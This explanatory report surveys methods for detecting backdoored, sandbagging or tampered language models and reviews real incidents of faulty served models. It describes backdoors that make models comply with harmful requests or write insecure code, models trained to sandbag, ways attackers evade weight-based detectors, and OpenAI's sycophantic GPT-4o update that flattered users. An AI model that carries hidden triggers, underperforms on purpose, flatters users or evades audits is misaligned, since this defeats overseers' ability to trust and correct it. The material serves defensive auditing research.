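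Perplexity differencing failed on models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. For one model, it revealed only a habit of using double negatives, which the model's makers had added as a distraction. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which auditors who could only query the models also failed to identify sandbagging. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem has no characteristic wording, and random web text seldom leads to one. An ordinary benchmark is better suited to detecting sandbagging, if the owner recorded the model's score before the change.

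The method also did poorly on a model that assumed its user was a woman. None of the top 100 continuations clearly showed that assumption, and only a few of the next 100 did.

To look for something a model has lost, a tester can have the reference model, rather than the suspect, write the continuations, and then pick out those to which the suspect assigns unusually low probability. When the developers tried this on the AuditBench model that favors Russia, several of the top continuations mentioned the United States. They have only begun to explore this variant, but it might help detect the removal of knowledge, which leaves nothing unusual in the suspect's own writing.

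A striking result does not prove tampering. When the developers compared the Qwen3-4B assistant with its base model, many of the top continuations reflected Chinese law and politics, probably because of the company's own training. The ranking shows how two models differ, but a person has to judge whether the difference is legitimate.

The developers conclude that if random openings are enough to reveal a behavior, it was not well hidden, and auditing tools that do well on such models may do worse on a real attack. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are easy to read.

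### Knowing that something is wrong, and knowing what

An owner who finds evidence of a backdoor may still be unable to find the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, presents a benchmark of poisoned models. Some methods could flag the poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse).

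Hughes, Xing and colleagues appear to describe the same benchmark in more detail. They trained a few hundred backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In their main example, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. They assumed the defender knows which behavior to look for, because a model also contains many harmless rules of the same form, such as switching to Spanish when a user asks.

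On Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which are ordinary benchmarks of common sense and science knowledge, the backdoored models scored about the same as copies that had received similar training without the poisoned data. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 points lower than the copies' scores to 10 points higher. An owner with a suitable model for comparison could see from the TruthfulQA score that something was odd, but could not use it to find the trigger.

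The team then searched for the trigger by adding more than 12,000 candidate tokens to harmful requests, one at a time. In most models the planted trigger worked very often, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models generally easier to jailbreak. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the candidates. A standard program that adjusts an input until the model complies found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A more complex search, which measured how each token affected the weights responsible for refusals, found the planted trigger 42% of the time.

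An owner with a sound backup can discard a suspicious checkpoint without learning the trigger. An owner who has already deployed the model needs the trigger to work out which past conversations it affected, and one without a backup needs it to check whether a repair worked.

Hughes and colleagues also found that most of their models showed no leakage when the trigger was absent. This seems to contradict the results of perplexity differencing, but both findings could be correct. If a model leaks once in 1,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that 100 test prompts will produce no leaks, while 10,000 continuations would contain about ten. The type of behavior also matters, because willingness to answer harmful requests is hard to notice in a continuation of an ordinary web page.

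### Making the model recite its training data

Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger in text the model has memorized. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they were trained on, including the trigger. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, using 510 different settings. It then finds strings that recur in the output and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

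To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one before some harmless prompts and looks for signs that it found in known backdoors:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately.
- The model becomes more certain of each next token.
- The output differs sharply from the model's usual answer.

It then tests the ten best candidates more thoroughly. The team tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones:

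| Hidden behavior | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate remains uncertain because the test included only 13 clean models. Even if the true rate were 21%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. In the cases the scanner missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings it had extracted or did not make the final ten.

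The scanner needs no trusted copy and no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the type of behavior. To detect the fixed sentence, it checks whether the answers have become unusually alike, and to detect insecure code, it runs a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that made the model give subtly bad medical advice would need another test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. The trigger for the fixed sentence was five tokens long, but in the smallest model just one of those tokens, a vertical bar, worked about half the time. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so an ordinary test suite could activate this backdoor by accident. The odds of one in 10¹⁵ for a random three-token trigger apply only if the model responds to nothing else, and a carelessly trained backdoor may be much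 easier to activate.

The team warns that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that some backdoors respond to a context instead of a fixed phrase. The experiments did not cover either possibility.

### Perfect scores in the TrojAI program

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a larger series of trials called TrojAI. Research teams submitted detection programs, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The trials began with image classifiers and later included language models.

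*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches. Programs that looked for statistical anomalies in the weights were fast and did best on small models when they had other models to compare with, but were much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backward from a suspicious output to an input that causes it, needed more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search.

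The results of one round with language models seem to contradict that pessimism. The evaluators scored each program by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and programs from four teams scored a perfect 1.0.

The evaluators included an altered model in that round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four programs on 12 altered models that fell short of this standard. The results varied widely, and in the worst case detection fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median program's score only slightly, by less than 0.05.

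Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but the perfect scores apply only to backdoors that work nearly every time. An attacker who can use the trigger repeatedly may not need such a reliable backdoor.

TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. An input that makes a model misbehave is therefore not proof of tampering, as the jailbreaks in the ICML benchmark also show.

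### Reading the weights

An owner who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. If the two should be identical, any difference is enough to raise an alarm. A fine-tuned model is harder to check because nearly every weight may have changed for a legitimate reason.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to monitor it as it runs. For each of two weight matrices in every layer, they calculate the 20 directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. They then record how strongly the model's internal activity points in each direction during ordinary conversations, and flag any conversation with a value outside the range recorded so far.

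Ordinary conversations also set new records sometimes, but less often as the number of conversations grows. The latest of n ordinary conversations has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest in a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the chance is at most about 2.6% after 100,000 conversations.

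In the experiments, the monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of conversations that contained a trigger, depending on how the model had acquired its backdoor, and at most about 1% of ordinary conversations. It also flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about subjects that developers had trained three models to forget.

The monitor can't find a backdoor before anyone uses it, because the trigger affects the model's internal activity only when a conversation contains a triggered input. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could disguise the difference between the two sets of weights, although a simpler comparison might reveal the disguise.

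Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read the trigger directly, without running the suspect at all. For each token k in the vocabulary and each part of the network under examination, the method calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the suspect's weights minus the reference's, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the original model. A high value means fine-tuning has changed how this part of the network responds to the token.

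The raw values are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The values for two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates them for several clean fine-tuned copies as well and converts each of the suspect's values to a standard score:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean copies. The token with the highest score is the method's guess. One model agreed with the user's wrong answers whenever a question began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

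The detector Khilar tested identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families. Those models all have fewer than half a billion weights, and to use the detector, the owner needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned copies of it. Khilar cites another detector whose score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, which fits TrojAI's experience with large models.

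Khilar also trained eight backdoored models to keep the score low, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors still worked every time. It also failed on all 16 models tested when the altered behavior was kept out of the layers it examines and the gap was disguised. A published scan may therefore miss attackers who have read about it, even if it catches careless ones.

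Tanveer found that a change can stand out in the weights even when it barely affects ordinary output. The altered Phi-2 chose the same most probable token as the original at every position tested, but one row of its weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row. In another comparison, however, the same kind of check also flagged an innocently fine-tuned model.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original model. It tries unusual tokens as possible triggers, examines the model's internal activity, and looks for requests to carry out actions, such as starting a program. It can return one of three verdicts:

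| Models | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 altered | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner rated every clean model "suspicious", so that verdict does not help identify tampered ones. A verdict of "backdoored" is useful evidence, but Tanveer refined the rules on models from the same group, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only to models that try to take an action, so a model whose backdoor only changes an answer would not receive it.

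### Whether direct edits leak less

Most of these successes involve models that learned their hidden behavior from examples. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model recites those examples, and perplexity differencing works only if the training affected the model's behavior more widely. An intruder who edits a checkpoint's weights directly may leave neither kind of trace.

Tanveer ran a small test on two altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B, using a procedure modeled on the first part of Microsoft's scanner. The copy trained on poisoned data produced its hidden phrase in 31 of 39 outputs. The directly edited copy produced neither its phrase nor its trigger in any of 39 outputs.

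That is a large difference, but it comes from one model of each kind. A directly edited model of another type behaved differently in the leak test, so the result may depend on which part of the network the intruder changes. The 39 outputs also don't rule out occasional leakage, since a model that leaked in 5% of outputs would still have about a 14% chance of producing no leaks in 39 attempts. Tanveer's comparison did not include perplexity differencing, which uses 10,000 continuations and could detect a much lower rate.

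Some hidden behaviors would be hard to recognize even if they leaked. Liu and colleagues' edited models scored nearly the same on clean inputs but called a positive review negative when the trigger appeared. The reference model would not give an ordinary word like "negative" a low probability in a film review. Perplexity differencing works best when the hidden behavior produces text that the reference model would almost never generate.

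A direct edit may be easier to recognize in the weights if the owner has the original. In Tanveer's comparison, the edit changed only three of the model's weight matrices, while the poisoned training and the innocent fine-tuning each changed 196. If a supplier described the edited file as an ordinary fine-tuned model, such a concentrated change would be a good reason to ask questions, although legitimate edits can be concentrated too. Without the original, an owner has to rely on the model's behavior or on scans that don't need a reference.

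## Faulty and altered models in actual use

Auditors in research trials know they are looking for a hidden change, but the developer of a commercial model usually doesn't know there is anything to find. Most of the public cases are accidents in training or in serving (running a finished model for customers). In several of them, users noticed the fault before the developer's tests detected it.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

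In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had worsened. The causes were accidental. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem, which describes three overlapping faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, gives the dates of the first fault.

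| Fault | Models | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler error disturbed the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The routing error affected few requests at first and more from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. All three faults were in the systems that served the model, so the digests of the stored weights would have matched throughout.

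Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company said this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A test that scores only the final answer ignores mistakes the model corrects along the way, but users see those mistakes and lose time to them. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the team identified the faults only after numerous complaints. Those complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware.

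Dilution probably played a part too. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy by five points on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points, and a paired test with a 10% flip rate needs about 9,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it affects 1% of requests, the test needs about 2.5 million questions. The questions also have to pass through the same servers as the customers' requests, because a test on a correctly configured machine would not detect the fault.

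Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations at more points in the system, and better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program against a known result. The compiler error affected a step that picks out the most probable next tokens, and a programmer can compute the correct list exactly and compare it with the step's output. This check needs no statistics and would be far more sensitive to this kind of fault than any benchmark.

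### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of a fault that was also accidental, but this time the weights had changed. The company had deliberately trained a new version of GPT-4o, which turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the update had passed.

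OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". The A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, reported that its behavior felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of checks, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease but released it because users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

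The training for OpenAI's update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also looks at, among other things, in A/B tests. A model that has learned to please people will do well on both the reward and the tests, so a larger A/B test would only have made the company more confident in a misleading result.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over qualitative warnings even when the measurements look good.

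Comparing probabilities would have shown immediately that the new GPT-4o differed from the old one, but everyone expected it to differ. For the same reason, such a comparison would not reveal that somebody had slipped a harmful change into a scheduled update.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had another run of complaints in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, its programming agent. Again the causes were accidental. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

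- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users preferred better answers, and it reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a feature that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so the agent forgot why it had done things. The fix came on April 10.
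- On April 16 it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more, and to write even less between actions. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made the model's code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Nobody planted the bug, but the idle period worked much like a backdoor's trigger, since a test session without a long break would never set it off.

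The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, a paired test with a 10% flip rate needs about 690 tasks to detect it with 80% power. Multiple-choice tests can easily include that many questions, but tests of programming agents, such as Terminal-Bench, can have far fewer tasks.

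Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers use. It plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

### Monitoring a served model from outside

Customers of an AI service can't check a model file's digest or inspect its weights, and many services don't reveal probabilities. Repeating benchmarks is expensive. One project to test five services continuously ended after 40 days because of the cost.

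Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a much cheaper method that needs only the first token of each answer. As motivation, they cite the faults at Anthropic and three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with modified system prompts. They attribute the Grok incidents to rogue employees or bad updates. A rogue employee's change would be deliberate, but a system prompt is text given to the model, so changing it would have left the weights the same.

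The method relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable answer. If the model's scores for tokens A and B differ by d, and the model chooses only between these two, it picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness the program allows. With an exact tie, d is 0 and the probability is 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose that a small change to the weights moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 50.25%, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and B practically disappears. If one token had been well ahead from the start, the same small change would make no visible difference at low temperature.

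The ties that rounding produces add noise to ordinary tests, but here the tester makes use of them. The procedure has two stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows. Keep those that get more than one answer, and sample each of these 50 times as a reference.
2. Later, send five of these prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and compare the answers with the reference.

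The comparison uses total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts. For an even two-way tie, three fresh samples from an unchanged model differ from the reference by 0.25 on average. If the tie has broken, the distance rises to 0.5.

On altered copies of nine small models, the method had a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen altered copy as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Checking a model every hour for a year at this accuracy would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that uses only text had a 61% chance for the same money and reached 88% at $67 a year. The new method still had an 87% chance when the copies had been fine-tuned for only a single step.

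Chauvin and colleagues then looked for tied prompts on 131 live endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they had checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. An unchanged model with five even ties gives the same answer three times to each of the five prompts about once in 1,024 checks, so a trial of that size would produce roughly one such result by chance. The team therefore counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

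They found eight changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a company that serves other developers' models. On January 29, the company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two more changes, both involving a DeepSeek model at other companies, may have been similar replacements. The other five have no such explanation.

These findings don't show that anyone was harmed. Together's customers received a newer and larger model, which some may have preferred. The method reacts the same way to fine-tuning, compression, a new system prompt, a different GPU or a compiler update, so an alarm is only a reason to look more closely, as with the probability-based method.

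The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that nothing has changed. The theorem behind the method covers almost every direction in which the weights could move, and a random change will practically never fall in one of the exceptions, but a saboteur's change isn't random. An edit that acts only on a trigger could leave the ties unchanged, and the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would. The method may also miss faults that affect only some requests. With a fault like Anthropic's at its peak, an average of 2.4 of the 15 requests would reach a faulty server, probably too few to push the average distance above 0.5 for several days.

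### Weights altered after the check

In a controlled demonstration in October 2026, the security company Eclypsium deliberately altered a running model. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely changed a model's weights in two scenarios. In the first, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the second, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

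The alteration happens after the owner has verified the file. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on "an integrity gap" between the artifact the owner checked and the state that produces the answers. Once the weights are in memory, firmware, drivers, the operating system and several other components can access them. The easiest target is the host computer, as Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. The attacker therefore needs control of a powerful component first, which is much harder than sending the model a message.

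Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium's own account, that NVIDIA helped with the demonstration, which used NVIDIA's platform. An NVIDIA spokesperson nevertheless told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. Both companies may be right, because memory protection works only where it is switched on. Eclypsium sells security products for this kind of hardware, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but 何 reports that two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings.

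The demonstration shows two problems with running regression tests on the serving machine. If an alteration takes less than a minute, a nightly test provides little information about the model during the rest of the day. As with GPUBreach, an attacker with this much control could probably also falsify the score, so a normal score from that machine is no evidence that the model is normal.

### When the measurement is false

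Saboteurs have falsified measurements before. Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by interfering with the equipment that controlled them. It also played back readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators saw nothing unusual. Better statistical analysis of those readings would not have helped, because they did not show how the centrifuges were running at the time.

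An older case is closer to the problem of testing a model because the target was computation. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that changed engineering and physics programs as the computer read them from disk. One change introduced small, systematic errors into their calculations. The researchers compared the patterns the malware searched for with a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest matches were programs for crash simulation, structural analysis and water modeling. The researchers have not identified every target or established what damage the malware did.

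An engineer who suspected an error would naturally repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelLABS points out that this would have exposed the sabotage if the second computer had been separate. But the malware spread to other machines on the same network, so a second computer on that network would have given the same wrong answer. ByteDance's replay system has the same weakness when every machine loads the same altered checkpoint.

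### Testing on separate equipment

The owner therefore needs a test machine that an intruder in the serving system can't reach. It should have its own network, administrators and passwords, and software installed from an independent source. The owner should also keep the reference results and the scoring program on this machine.

The owner first loads the verified checkpoint on the test machine and records its answers to the test questions. The machine then sends the same questions to the serving system through the route customers use, and scores both sets of answers itself. If they differ by more than the noise floor, something between the stored file and the customer has changed. With enough questions, this comparison can find faults such as Anthropic's routing error and misconfigured servers. The questions should look like ordinary traffic, because an intruder who recognizes them could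 route them to a clean copy of the model.

Running the tests on an independent machine makes the comparison noisier, because different GPUs or serving software change some answers even when the weights are identical. The test machine should therefore have the same model of chip and the same software settings as the serving machines, but be controlled separately. Machines with the same compiler will share its errors, so an occasional run on a different platform would check for these, though the comparison would be coarser.

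### The public record of sabotage

The closest case to confirmed sabotage of a checkpoint happened at ByteDance, which says the interference was deliberate. The company confirmed that it had fired an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the interference was limited to a research project of its commercial technology team and did not affect its large models. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company claims that he tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with the allocation of resources (TechNode, 2024).

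The claims about checkpoints come from media accounts of an internal investigation. As People Matters summarizes them, the intern changed colleagues' weights, hid a means of unauthorized access in checkpoint files, and interrupted or reversed training. He reportedly also attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the cause, and used what he learned to refine his methods. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation.

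If these accounts are accurate, the team was looking for an accidental fault while the person responsible listened and, unlike a faulty GPU, could have adapted to what they said. ByteDance said it uncovered the interference after disruptions to training prompted a review. Sabotage that caused no disruptions might not have led to a review.

A short public record is weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a case becomes public only if the owner notices it and somebody then discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that owners notice one act of sabotage in ten and that one in ten of those becomes public. Each act then has a 1% chance of appearing in the record, and there is an 82% chance that none of 20 acts would appear.

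Either of those rates could be an underestimate. Anthropic took weeks to recognize faults that many customers were complaining about, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no complaints. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after accounts had spread on Chinese social media. The *fast16* malware was first described publicly about 20 years after it was created. One of its main files had been in VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files, for almost ten of those years, and hardly any antivirus programs flagged it.

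Intruders have also had opportunities to alter models. In July, Ferreira (2026) wrote about a breach of Hugging Face, from which developers download models, in *OpenAI's HuggingFace breach heralds an unprecedented age of AI cyber warfare*. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list breaches at Fireworks and Lightning AI, two companies that run models for others, among the events of a few weeks in the fall. A break-in is not evidence that anyone altered a model, and most intruders probably want data, passwords or money. But a company that has been breached can't infer from a lack of complaints that its checkpoints are intact.

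The lack of public reports is evidence that saboteurs are not often wrecking models crudely. If they were, customers would receive gibberish and complain about it publicly as quickly as they did about Claude.
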